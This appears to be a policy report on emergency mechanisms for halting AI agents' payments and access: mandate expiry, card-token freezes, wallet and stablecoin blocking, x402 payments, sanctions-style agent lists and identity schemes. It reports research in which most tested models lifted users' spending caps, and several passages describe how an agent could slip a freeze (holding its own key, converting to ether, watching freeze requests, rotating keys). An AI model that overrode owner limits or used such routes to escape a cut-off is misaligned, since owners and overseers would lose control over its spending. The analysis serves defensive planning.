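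AP2 also lets a company refuse a purchase by answering that it does not support mandates for this action. The agent's software may treat that answer as a signal to switch to an ordinary checkout, where the employee would have to buy the ticket herself. An official could see from the signed receipts that companies were refusing purchases.

### Ending a mandate early

AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The sample in AP2's *Agent Authorization* lasts 3,600 seconds, so it would lapse within an hour even if nobody intervened. But the employee wants her agent to watch the fare for a month and rebook if it drops, so the shortest expiry her mandate could have is about a month, 720 times as long as the sample's.

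AP2's core specification and authorisation model define no procedure for revoking a mandate before it expires. Companies that use AP2 could add one, because a mandate may carry any field from AP2's credential format, including an optional status field that can point to a list of revoked credentials. However, AP2 doesn't require merchants or credential providers to check such a list.

AP2 allows new kinds of limits, so a card network could also define one that requires the agent to be absent from a suspension list at the moment of payment. AP2 requires a mandate to fail if the company checking it does not recognise one of its limits. The new limit would not help with mandates that users had already signed without it.

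Removing an agent's maker from a trust list is a cruder way to stop many agents at once. In one of AP2's two models, the maker signs the mandate after obtaining the user's consent, and merchants and credential providers accept the signature because they trust that maker. A credential provider that removed a maker from its list would reject all the mandates that maker had signed, including unexpired ones, without needing to know how many agents the maker had. But merchants and credential providers that don't share a list would each have to make the change separately.

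In AP2's other model, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential that she uses to authorise any number of agents. The companies checking her mandates trust that issuer and do not need to trust each agent's maker, so removing a maker would not work. They could stop accepting her credential, but that would stop all her agents at once. Waiting for it to expire is impractical, since the sample credential is valid for more than six years.

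Expiry limits how long an agent can keep spending, but not how often. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt failed. The agent is responsible for following this rule, so a credential provider that doesn't trust the agent would have to keep its own record of purchases.

### Who could suspend an agent

The schemes differ most in whether one company could stop everybody. The middle columns below are inferences from how each scheme works.

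| Scheme | Who admits the agent | Who could stop one agent or one developer's agents | Who could stop all agents in the scheme | What the public documents provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay and Agent Pay for Machines | Mastercard | Mastercard; an issuer, for its own customers | Mastercard | Registration and spending limits, but no suspension procedure in the launch announcements |
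| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Visa, directly or through an enabler | Visa; an enabler, for companies it brought in | Visa | Registration, but no suspension procedure in the integration guide |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The AI platform and its payment processor | The platform or the processor | No single company | Revocation of single tokens, through Stripe |
| AP2 | The companies that check mandates, or an issuer they trust | Each credential provider or merchant | No single company | Expiry, but no early revocation in the core specification |

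Private rules may cover more than this, since Visa leaves proprietary material and some security details out of its public rulebook. A network that vets agents before admitting them almost certainly keeps the right to remove them. But a government planning a cut-off would need to know in advance who at Visa or Mastercard could decide to remove agents, and whether that decision would apply to one agent or all of them.

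### JPMorgan's block and the agents that tokens miss

Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reported that in October 2026 JPMorgan barred outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, citing security risks. A month later, the bank was also blocking purchases when customers gave an agent their card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (November 13, 2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, so a customer whose JPMorgan card failed could give the agent another bank's card.

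A freeze on agent tokens would miss the payments that JPMorgan was trying to block. When an agent types a card number into an airline's checkout page, the authorisation request may contain nothing to show that an agent was involved. The request has no Agentic Token, so the purchase could still go through if Mastercard suspended every one of them. The agent may also never have registered with Visa or signed a mandate. The issuer would have to guess whether an agent was involved, using clues such as the device, the network address or an unusual pattern of spending.

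A one-time virtual card also hides the agent from the shop, which sees an ordinary card number. The customer's own bank may see only a charge from the company that supplied the card, but that company knows what the card is for. PYMNTS reports that Stripe uses such cards for agents' purchases. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes single-use cards with permissions for each card and fraud controls at authorisation, so Stripe could decline these payments itself.

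A network could instead block the virtual cards' whole number range, but that might also block cards businesses use for staff expenses. Merchants separately object to Stripe's cards, which they say count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

A token freeze alone would therefore affect the agents that are easiest to identify, and some owners would respond by giving their agents a card number. Before an emergency, card companies can encourage people to use registered agents. American Express protects customers against agents' errors only if the agent is registered, according to its *The next generation of commerce*. A group of six banks wants each payment to include more information, such as an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (September 2026). This record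 would also help an issuer find agents' payments when it needed to stop them.

Issuers, like websites, could ask customers to confirm every new purchase during an emergency. European rules already require a similar check for many online payments. Confirmation would catch purchases by agents that type in card numbers, even if no one had identified them as agents. It would not stop subscriptions an agent had already set up, but Visa lets issuers block those through a separate service.

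### Limits the agent cannot change

A spending cap limits the damage before anyone orders a freeze, but only if the agent cannot raise it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine lifted spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The card issuer or the network should therefore enforce the cap and require a person to approve any increase. An emailed code would be weak proof of approval, because the agent may be able to read the owner's email.

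An agent can stay within its spending cap and still make an expensive mistake. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of an agent that books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. Mastercard's technology chief, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh that the key is to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and to let a person refuse.

Ordinary software can catch some of the other errors. *Agent Money Benchmark* recorded 141 scams, of which 112 were repeat charges or prices above the listed one. A program outside the agent could detect both by checking earlier receipts and the price list before releasing the money. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks, so these checks matter most for agents running on weaker models.

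Issuers could also impose a partial freeze by lowering spending caps. If a bank lowered the limit on agent tokens to €20 a day, the Lisbon agent could still pay for a small data service but not for the flight.

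## What can be frozen when an agent holds cryptocurrency?

A company that issues a dollar-linked token can freeze an agent's balance in that token, even if the agent runs on a laptop with a downloaded model. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so an agent that holds its own key can usually keep spending them. If another company holds the key, that company can refuse the agent's payments in any currency. The biggest test of such freezes came in October 2026, when hackers stole $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance and companies stopped about 45% of the money.

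### Who holds the key

A crypto wallet holds the signing key for an address, which is a long string of characters. The address's balance is recorded on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. Anyone with the key can sign a payment, and the network will accept it without a bank's approval. If the employee gives her Lisbon agent $50 in crypto to pay for fare data, who can stop the agent from spending it depends on where the key is.

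A wallet company that keeps an agent's key works much like a bank. The agent requests a payment, and the company's software either signs it or rejects it. The company knows which wallets it created for agents, so it could refuse to sign for all of them while still signing for other customers.

The agent's software and the wallet company can also each hold a share of the key and produce signatures together, without either ever having the whole key. If every signature needs both shares, the company can stop the agent by refusing to use its share. Some designs accept any two of three shares and leave the third with the owner as a backup. The agent could then sign without the company if it got hold of the backup.

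When the agent's software holds the whole key, it can spend the money without a wallet company's approval. Shutting down the agent's machine may not stop the spending, because a copy of the key works on any other computer. The owner's best response is to move the money to a new wallet before the agent spends it, but she can do this only if she also has the key.

*Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026) warns that a business that keeps its own keys may still lose control of its stablecoins, which are tokens that issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

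### Wallets made for agents

Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, launched Agent Wallets in May 2026. An owner can limit how much USDC the agent may spend in a given period and list the addresses it may or may not pay. The wallet checks each transaction against these rules before carrying it out, according to Circle (2026).

The crypto exchange Coinbase launched a similar product, Agentic Wallets, in February 2026. Owners can cap the agent's spending per session and per transaction. Coinbase keeps the keys in protected hardware that the model cannot read, so it should be able to stop an agent by refusing to sign its transactions. Circle did not say in its announcement who holds the keys to its Agent Wallets. If Circle holds them, or a share needed to sign, it could block payments in other companies' tokens as well as in USDC.

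Both products let the owner set the everyday limits. In a mass revocation, the wallet company would have to override those settings for thousands of owners at once, and neither company has announced a procedure for that.

### A one-cent payment, step by step

Many of these wallets can pay through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025. It attaches a payment to an ordinary web request, and its name comes from 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". The buyer needs no account or API key. If the Lisbon agent wanted to buy a fare history for one cent, the purchase would go like this:

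1. The harness requests the fare history from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and lists the ways to pay, including the price, the blockchain and the seller's address.
3. The harness picks one, and the wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, that recipient and a short period. In an example from Avalanche, a blockchain that supports x402, the authorisation is valid for 65 seconds.
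4. The harness sends the request again with the signed authorisation in a header.
5. The server checks the signature, or asks a facilitator to do so. A facilitator is a company that handles x402 payments for sellers. No money moves during this check, as Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* explains.
6. The server or the facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract, the program on the blockchain that records who owns the tokens. The contract moves the cent.
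7. The server sends the fare history with a confirmation of the payment.

Four kinds of organisation could make this purchase fail:

| Who | What they could do | When it would not work |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet company | Refuse to sign in step 3 | The agent's software holds the whole key |
| Facilitator | Refuse to check or submit the payment in steps 5 and 6 | The seller uses another facilitator or submits the payment itself |
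| Seller | Refuse the request in step 2 or 5 | The seller doesn't recognise the buyer as an agent |
| Token issuer | Block the buyer's or seller's address, so that the contract rejects the transfer in step 6 | The issuer doesn't know the address, or the agent pays in a token with no issuer |

A facilitator could stop many sellers' x402 sales without affecting the stablecoin payments that people send each other directly. Coinbase's *x402 Facilitator* offers sellers separate "verify" and "settle" services, and Coinbase could refuse to provide either. But facilitators are optional. Spark's *x402* notes that anyone can submit a signed authorisation to the contract, so a seller whose facilitator withdrew could submit authorisations itself.

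The short validity period helps in an emergency. If every wallet company stopped signing at noon, authorisations like the one in Avalanche's example would expire by about 12:01, whereas the AP2 mandate for the employee's fare watch would last a month.

Stopping x402 payments could also prevent some agents from conversing. An agent can use x402 to buy any web service, including text from a model, so one that pays for each model request this way would be unable to reply once its payments stopped. Most people use chatbots through a free account or a subscription and would notice no change.

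### Blocking an address

USDC's contract rejects any transfer whose sender or recipient is on its blacklist. Only an address with the "blocklister" role can add to the list, and Circle controls that role. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026) reports that Circle can block addresses on every blockchain where it issues its stablecoins. The tokens stay at the blocked address, but nobody can move them. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, has a similar power. crypto.news reports that a crime unit Tether runs with the blockchain TRON and the analysis company TRM Labs has frozen $450 million.

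The blacklist contains addresses because the contract has no other information about the holders. It doesn't record whether a person, a company's payroll program or an AI agent signed a payment. An agent that holds its own keys can create a new address in less than a second, but it can't move tokens out of a blocked one. If a wallet company pools its customers' money, one address can hold the funds of thousands of people, and freezing that address would affect all of them.

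Circle would need a list of agents' addresses to freeze a whole class of them. Wallet companies could supply much of it. Payments on public blockchains are visible, so analysts could add addresses that have paid through x402, though some of those would belong to ordinary programs. Circle is unusually well placed because it issues the token, offers wallets for agents and, according to its documentation, operates two facilitators.

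Circle could pause the USDC contract on a blockchain without a list of addresses. This would stop every USDC transfer there, including those by exchanges and businesses. Most of the roughly $77 billion of USDC in circulation in April 2026 was unconnected to agents.

### The Binance theft

Issuers can freeze stolen tokens within about an hour of a theft starting, as Tether and Circle did after the theft from Binance on October 29, 2026. The thieves began emptying Binance's wallets at about 4:05 p.m. New York time and took most of the money in about 20 minutes. A security researcher, Taylor Monahan, warned Tether at 4:38 p.m., according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). Tether froze 971 million USDT at 5:01 p.m. and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026), which relies on TRM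 Labs' timeline.

Tether acted 23 minutes after the warning, but nearly an hour after the theft began. The freeze still caught a large sum because the thieves had left it in one receiving wallet. Other organisations each acted separately and took longer. Ripple, which issues a smaller stablecoin, froze its tokens at 6:01 p.m., and the fifth organisation to act did so a little after 8 p.m.

Early accounts of how much Tether froze differed by more than $500 million. Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026) gives both 975 million and 1.567 billion USDT. The lower figure probably covers only the main receiving wallet, since TRM Labs later counted about 1.77 billion in all. Binance reported on November 3 that $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion had been frozen or otherwise stopped.

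A freeze could not reach the rest of the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) estimated that the attacker still held roughly $2.4 billion, which Novaknown reports was in bitcoin and ether. Ripple could freeze its stablecoin but not XRP, a separate cryptocurrency associated with the company, and the attacker kept about $296 million of stolen XRP.

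The thieves also converted some stablecoins before the issuers could freeze them. They spent about 325 million USDT on ether, paying more than 10% above the market price. They put another 60 million USDT into Aave, a lending service, as security for a loan of ether. If Tether had frozen those tokens afterwards, it would have hurt whoever held them by then. An AI agent could convert its stablecoins the same way, or avoid the need to by holding ether from the start.

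Ether held on a secondary network can sometimes be seized. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers, and the council took 8,426 ether out of the attacker's wallet that night. It had done something similar in April after a theft from KelpDAO, a crypto investment service. Global Ledger found that those thieves first moved the money 1 minute and 48 seconds after the attack. The council secured 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, two days later, but the thieves had moved another 75,700 ether to Ethereum itself, where the council has no such power.

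Exchanges can still refuse to buy or convert bitcoin and ether from an address they distrust. Coinbase, for example, blocked transactions involving the compromised Binance wallets. Such refusals make the money harder to spend, but the holder can still send it to anyone who will accept it.

Binance's investigation did not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft. But the thieves were under time pressure and expected a freeze, so the case is a fair guide to how an agent's money might stay out of reach of a freeze if its owner or an attacker prepared for a cut-off. Most owners probably wouldn't prepare, and issuers could freeze much more of their agents' money.

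### Six hours without a freeze

Circle did not intervene in April 2026, when hackers linked to North Korea stole $285 million from Drift, a crypto exchange unrelated to Salesloft's chatbot of the same name. The hackers converted the stolen tokens into USDC and moved it off the Solana blockchain (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*).

CryptoSlate, citing the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT, reports that more than $280 million in USDC moved in over 100 transactions in roughly six hours. Particle.news' *Circle Defends USDC Freeze Policy, Urges Circuit Breakers After Drift Hack* puts the amount at about $230 million, so the higher figure may be the value of everything stolen. Unchained reports that the hackers used Circle's own transfer service during American business hours and kept USDC in several wallets for one to three hours before converting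 it. Whichever total is right, Circle had plenty of time to freeze the USDC.

Circle says it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. Its *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) agrees that the tools for faster intervention exist but argues that the law authorising their use is still incomplete. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that a private company freezing money at its own discretion would face a "moral quandary". According to Bankless, he also wants a legal carve-out to protect issuers from liability.

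Circle's terms give it more freedom to freeze funds than this reply suggests. CryptoSlate found that the terms let Circle block addresses it decides, "in its sole discretion", may be tied to illegal activity. A separate policy allows a freeze to protect the security of the network. Circle probably had the contractual power to act in April and chose not to take the legal risk. In October it froze the Binance money within an hour, "in coordination with law enforcement", so waiting for the authorities does not have to take long.

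Tether acts more readily on its own judgement, but its procedure has caused delays. Several people have to approve a freeze on Ethereum or TRON, and the first request is visible on the blockchain before the others confirm it. AMLBot, a compliance company, reported in May 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million out of targeted addresses during these delays since 2017. One delay lasted 44 minutes. An agent that watched the blockchain for these requests could move its money in seconds.

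A quick freeze can also affect the wrong people. On March 23, 2026, Circle froze 16 business wallets in connection with a sealed civil case in the United States. The wallets belonged to exchanges, casinos and currency traders that ZachXBT said did not appear to be connected. Circle later unfroze five of the wallets, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). CryptoSlate reports that Circle lifts a freeze only after formal confirmation that the legal or security reason no longer applies. If an emergency order named 100,000 addresses and 1% were mistakes, the owners of 1,000 addresses would have to wait for that confirmation.

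Owners whose money was rightly frozen would also need a way to get it back. A freeze doesn't change who owns the tokens, so the US Justice Department had to file a court case on November 23 to take ownership of more than $1.1 billion in USDC from the Binance theft that Circle had already frozen (Stone, 2026, *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers*). After an emergency cut-off, the issuer could simply remove the agents' addresses from the blacklist.

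### What the law requires

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze, seize, destroy or block the transfer of their tokens, and to do so when lawfully ordered. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency and must be open to review or appeal. Foreign issuers need the same ability if their stablecoins are to trade on American platforms. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

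It also says that an order must identify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity". An order to freeze the money of "all AI agents" would probably fail that test, while one with a list of addresses would have a much better chance. Officials would therefore have to get the list from wallet companies and analysts first.

The European Union's main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, has no equally explicit requirement to build a freeze function into a token. National authorities can seek asset freezes in market-abuse cases, and issuers must freeze the funds of anyone under EU sanctions. The United States has also applied sanctions to crypto addresses, including those of the mixing service Tornado Cash. Under its freeze policy, Circle recognises orders from American and French authorities.

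### How much agents spend this way

Agents' crypto payments were still small in the spring of 2026. Circle reported that x402 processed $24.24 million in the 30 days to April 29, or about $800,000 a day. The 30-day total equaled about 0.03% of the USDC then in circulation. In March, Bloomberg Law ran an article headlined *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026).

The true figure for AI agents could be higher or lower. Any program can pay through x402, so the total may include ordinary scripts and developers' tests, and it leaves out agents that send tokens directly. Agent use has also grown quickly since April. Circle sells these services, so it has an interest in showing demand.

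A freeze in April would therefore have disrupted very little commerce. It might still have been useful, because an agent that steals or misdirects money can move far more than agents normally spend. USDC accounted for 99.8% of the value of x402 payments, so Circle could have stopped nearly all of them if it had known the addresses, at least until sellers began to accept another token.

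## Could sanctions and anti-money-laundering screening be a template for blocking agents?

Sanctions screening is a good template for cutting off the companies that run agents, but a poor one for cutting off individual agents. Thousands of American firms already have to refuse the same targets and can face penalties if they don't. But screening relies on identities that change slowly, and an agent can get a new key in seconds. When the US Treasury sanctioned the Tornado Cash software in 2022, the software kept running, and the Treasury eventually lost in court.

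### How a sanctions list works

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. The process starts with a designation, which officially puts a named target on a list of parties that others may not deal with. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that a target may qualify through its conduct, through its status (such as a role in a certain government), or by supporting or acting for someone already on the list.

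OFAC publishes the names of sanctions targets on its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, which has thousands of entries. An entry can include aliases, a date of birth, a passport number or a crypto address, which help a bank tell the target from others with the same name. Anyone can download the list or sign up for email alerts when it changes.

The ban also covers some companies that aren't on the list. Under the 50 Percent Rule, a bank must treat a company as blocked if listed persons together own at least half of it. For example, a company is blocked if one listed person owns 30% of it and another owns 20%.

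Banks use software to compare their customers and payments with the sanctions list, and staff review possible matches. If a match is real, the bank blocks the money by moving it into a separate account that earns interest. The blocked person still owns the money but cannot use it. If the law forbids a payment but no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank rejects the payment instead. The bank must report either action to OFAC within 10 business days.

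A firm can owe a civil penalty even if it had no reason to know it was breaking the rules. In January 2025 the maximum under the main sanctions law was $377,700 per violation. OFAC may be more lenient if the firm had a sound screening programme, and may halve the base penalty if the firm reports itself.

A general licence lets anyone who meets its conditions do something that sanctions would otherwise forbid, without having to apply. A specific licence requires an application and covers only the applicant's transaction. A person on a sanctions list can also petition to be removed, for example by showing that the conduct that led to the listing has changed.

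### Looking for behaviour instead of names

Banks also monitor accounts for money laundering, using software that looks for suspicious patterns rather than listed names. One such pattern is repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the level above which American banks must report cash transactions. An analyst investigates and, if the pattern still looks suspicious, files a confidential report with the Treasury's financial crime bureau, generally within 30 days. Filing a report does not freeze the money. American firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023.

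Similar monitoring could find agents that nobody has listed. A bank might flag an account that pays 40 new recipients within a minute, though an ordinary payroll program could also make payments this way. In an emergency, the bank couldn't wait weeks for an investigation, so it would have to hold the payments first.

### The same steps for agents

| Step | In finance | For agents | Main difficulty |
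|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | OFAC decides that a target meets legal criteria | An agency decides that an operator, a model or a group of agents is dangerous | The law must define the group |
| List | Names, aliases, birth dates, crypto addresses | Keys, agent IDs, operators, model versions | Some identifiers change within seconds |
| 50 Percent Rule | Covers companies that listed persons own | Covers sub-agents that a listed agent creates | Services may not see which agent created another |
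| Screening | Banks check customers and payments | Websites, banks and email providers check each agent's requests | Many agents show no ID |
| Blocking or rejecting | The bank freezes money or refuses a payment | The service freezes a balance or refuses a request | Tasks may stop halfway |
| Reporting | Within 10 business days | Within hours, with a count of refused requests | Small firms may lack the records |
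| Penalties | No proof of fault | A fine for serving a listed agent | Firms may refuse people as well, to be safe |
| Licences | General or specific | Exemptions for conversation, hospitals or read-only access | Officials must write them beforehand |
| Removal | Petition and review | Automatic expiry and a fast appeal | A long review could outlast the emergency |
| Behaviour monitoring | Reports of suspicious activity | Holds on unusually fast or repetitive actions | Ordinary programs behave similarly |

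The licences matter most for letting people keep talking to AI systems. OFAC's main list bars Americans from almost all dealings with anyone on it. If OFAC listed the company that makes the Lisbon agent, an American AI developer would have to stop selling that company plain text as well as tool use, though a general licence could exempt text. OFAC also keeps narrower lists that forbid only certain activities, such as trading a company's shares. An agent list that banned tool calls and payments but allowed conversation would be closer to these.

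### What would the list name?

A list entry has to keep working after the operator (the person or company that runs the agent) tries to evade it by copying the agent, renaming it or replacing its keys, all of which are easy to do.

| The list names | After copying | After renaming | After replacing keys | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key | Catches only copies that use the same key | Still works | Fails | Any other agent that shares the key |
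| An agent ID | Fails unless the copy's ID links to the original | Works if somebody other than the operator issues the ID | Works if the issuer keeps the same ID | Usually nobody |
| An operator | Still works | Still works | Works if the new keys are registered to the operator | All of the operator's other agents |
| A developer | Works if the copy uses the developer's service | Still works | Still works | All of the developer's other customers |
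| A model version | Covers every copy, if services can recognise the model | Fails if the operator can choose the label | Makes no difference | Everyone else who uses that version |

Signing keys are the easiest identifiers to check and to replace. If 10,000 agents each took a new key every hour, a blocklist of keys would need 240,000 new entries a day.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID has one part for the system and another for the instance. Different services could use it to recognise the same faulty agent, which can still go to another service if one service only cancels its API token.

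The IDs would also link agents to the sub-agents they create. In one hypothetical case, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. An agent list could use the same links to extend a block to sub-agents, much as the 50 Percent Rule extends sanctions to subsidiaries.

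A user could break the link between an old instance and a new one by copying the old one's inputs across by hand. Users could also lend their IDs, or run agents themselves without a company that issues IDs. If services cannot verify the IDs, an attacker could attach an innocent user's ID to a harmful agent, and the list would block that user. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID cryptographically to the instance's output.

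If the danger came from one model, officials would want to name that model version, but an airline cannot see which model wrote a booking request. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) comes closer to solving this by treating the agent's program as its identity. The system produces a cryptographic proof that this program ran, and ties it to an operator who has passed a biometric check. This prevents one program from posing as another, but it is less useful for a list of banned programs, because editing a program would presumably give it a new identity.

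The operator is usually the best target. A company that copies its agents and replaces all their keys is still legally the same company. It could set up a new company, but that takes longer than making a key, and an ownership rule could cover the new company too. However, blocking the operator would also cut off its harmless agents.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identity to mean a link between an agent's actions and a responsible human. "Thick" identity means telling agents apart by their goals, which the law would need to do to punish or reward the agents themselves. An emergency block mainly needs thin identity, since its purpose is to stop actions, not to deter the agent.

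Even thin identity can be hard to establish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who taps "Yes" to let an agent improve the home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and works with other companies' models. When the FBI arrives three months later to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. A list could name the user, but tapping "Yes" was the user's only involvement.

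### Know your agent

A sanctions list works partly because banks must identify customers before opening accounts, a rule known as "know your customer". Without it, a listed person could invent a name. Several projects now propose a "know your agent" check.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) sets out five checks, including who stands behind the agent, which model and tools it uses, what it may do, and who can pause or revoke it. Checking has to continue after registration, because an agent may change its tools or switch models. KYAPay, a protocol that South describes, puts verified identity and payment details into one signed token, so an agent can register with a new service and pay it in one step.

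A software package called *KYA* (2026) could help distribute an emergency list. It accepts signed recommendations from outside the company, checks the signature and expiry date, and applies only those that make the company's rules stricter. But by default the operator has to approve each one, so one that arrives at night might wait until morning.

Agent identity schemes also rely on the operator. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an agent has no fingerprint or face, so the usual approach is to treat it as a replaceable piece of software and link it cryptographically to a person or organisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that existing protocols don't settle who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether these schemes would work at scale.

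Registration would make a block much harder to evade. An agent can get past a list of banned keys by using a new key, but a service that admits only registered agents would still refuse it. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues advise against shutting out agents without IDs and suggest milder restrictions, such as rate limits. That is sensible in normal times, but in an emergency a service could admit only registered agents for a few days.

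*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving agents a separate channel into each service. If a harmful program began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that channel and leave the human one open. The paper says agents might choose the channel because ordinary websites are hard for them to use, but warns that this incentive could soon disappear. By autumn 2026 agents were shopping on ordinary websites in their owners' browsers, so services would probably have to offer another incentive, such as higher rate limits.

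The organisation that issues IDs or certificates also has to check the holders properly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits, say, 100 ether into a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can withdraw 100 ether to a different address, and outsiders cannot easily tell which deposit it came from. In 2020 the developers gave up control of the pools in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could change or delete the pools' programs.

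OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. According to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), OFAC had never sanctioned a software protocol that was not a legal entity.

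The notice from OFAC (2022) identified the target by its name, two aliases, a website and 38 Ethereum addresses, one of them listed twice. Three months later OFAC replaced the designation with one that covered 53 addresses.

Six users sued with funding from Coinbase. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could own the unchangeable programs, because nobody could control them or keep others from using them.

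The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts or services, which its own rules count as property. The court answered that a contract needs two parties and that these programs were tools for providing a service. Unlike the vending machine to which the lower court had compared them, the programs had no owner who could turn them off. The court also noted that they were still running, so the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

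The sanctions stayed in force after the ruling (Fidelity, *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*). The Treasury chose not to appeal and removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025 (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025), but Roman Semenov, one of the developers, stayed on the list (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*). The Treasury argued that the removal had made the lawsuit pointless, while the users still wanted a judgment (Paul Hastings, *A Whirlwind of Change*). The district court gave them one in late April, declaring the designation unlawful and barring the Treasury from enforcing it.

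The ruling would not protect most AI agents. The Lisbon agent, for example, runs on a machine that its maker rents and can switch off, and it spends somebody's money. That makes it more like a program that its operator can still change, which the Treasury may still be able to block. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses the difference between such programs and ones that nobody can change.

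Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers cannot recall downloaded copies, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not switch off the pools. But each copy is on a computer that somebody owns, so a court might decide the property question differently. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list. It was interpreting a 1977 law aimed at foreign threats, and noted that Congress could update it. A new law for agents could avoid the property question by specifying which requests companies must refuse.

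### How well screening works

Banks and software vendors commonly estimate that more than 90% of screening alerts are false. An employee reviews the alerts before an account is frozen, so most of them do not lead to a freeze. An emergency order to block AI agents might leave no time for that review.

Screening mistakes affect customers. A comment on OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024) gave the example of a bank that blocks an American's money because the person's name resembles one on the sanctions list. OFAC guidance now lets the bank release the money itself and report the error. Customers cannot use that procedure, so they must persuade the bank to act or apply to OFAC for a licence.

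A list of signing keys would produce few false matches, because different keys do not resemble each other the way names can. Errors would come from listing the wrong key or from missing agents that had changed keys.

Firms can be slow to find existing customers who are on the list. According to *OFAC FAQ 32*, a commentary on OFAC's guidance, the 10-day reporting period starts when a firm realises it must block something, not when the duty to block begins. *Civil Enforcement Information (FOV)* discusses a case in which Visa found and blocked existing accounts only after that duty had begun. One case does not show how long firms usually take, but it suggests an agent list should come with a deadline for searching existing accounts.

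After the US sanctioned Tornado Cash, Circle blocked the listed addresses within about a day, while Tether said it would wait for a request from law enforcement.

Some companies went further than the sanctions required. GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code and suspended its developers' accounts, although OFAC later said that people could still view and discuss the code. Somebody also used Tornado Cash to send small amounts of ether to well-known people who had not asked for it, and Aave's website blocked some of the recipients. Companies are more likely to be this cautious when they can be penalized without proof of fault. A shop that faced a fine for serving a listed agent might turn away every customer that showed any sign of being automated.

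Sanctions also don't stop a determined target from acting. North Korea's Lazarus Group has been on OFAC's sanctions list since 2019, yet TRM Labs attributed the October 2026 theft from Binance to North Korea. Being on the list mainly makes stolen money harder to spend.

### One list for thousands of firms

The best argument for copying sanctions screening is that much of the system already exists. OFAC's rules bind every American citizen and company, including companies' foreign branches. Banks already download the sanctions list, employ people to review matches and know whom to call at OFAC. The government can publish one entry without negotiating with each bank. No other way of cutting off agents has a comparable system for coordinating so many companies.

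That advantage is smaller outside finance. Airlines and email providers must obey sanctions too, but most don't check a government list every time a program sends a request. They would need new software, and their agent customers would need IDs that the software could read.

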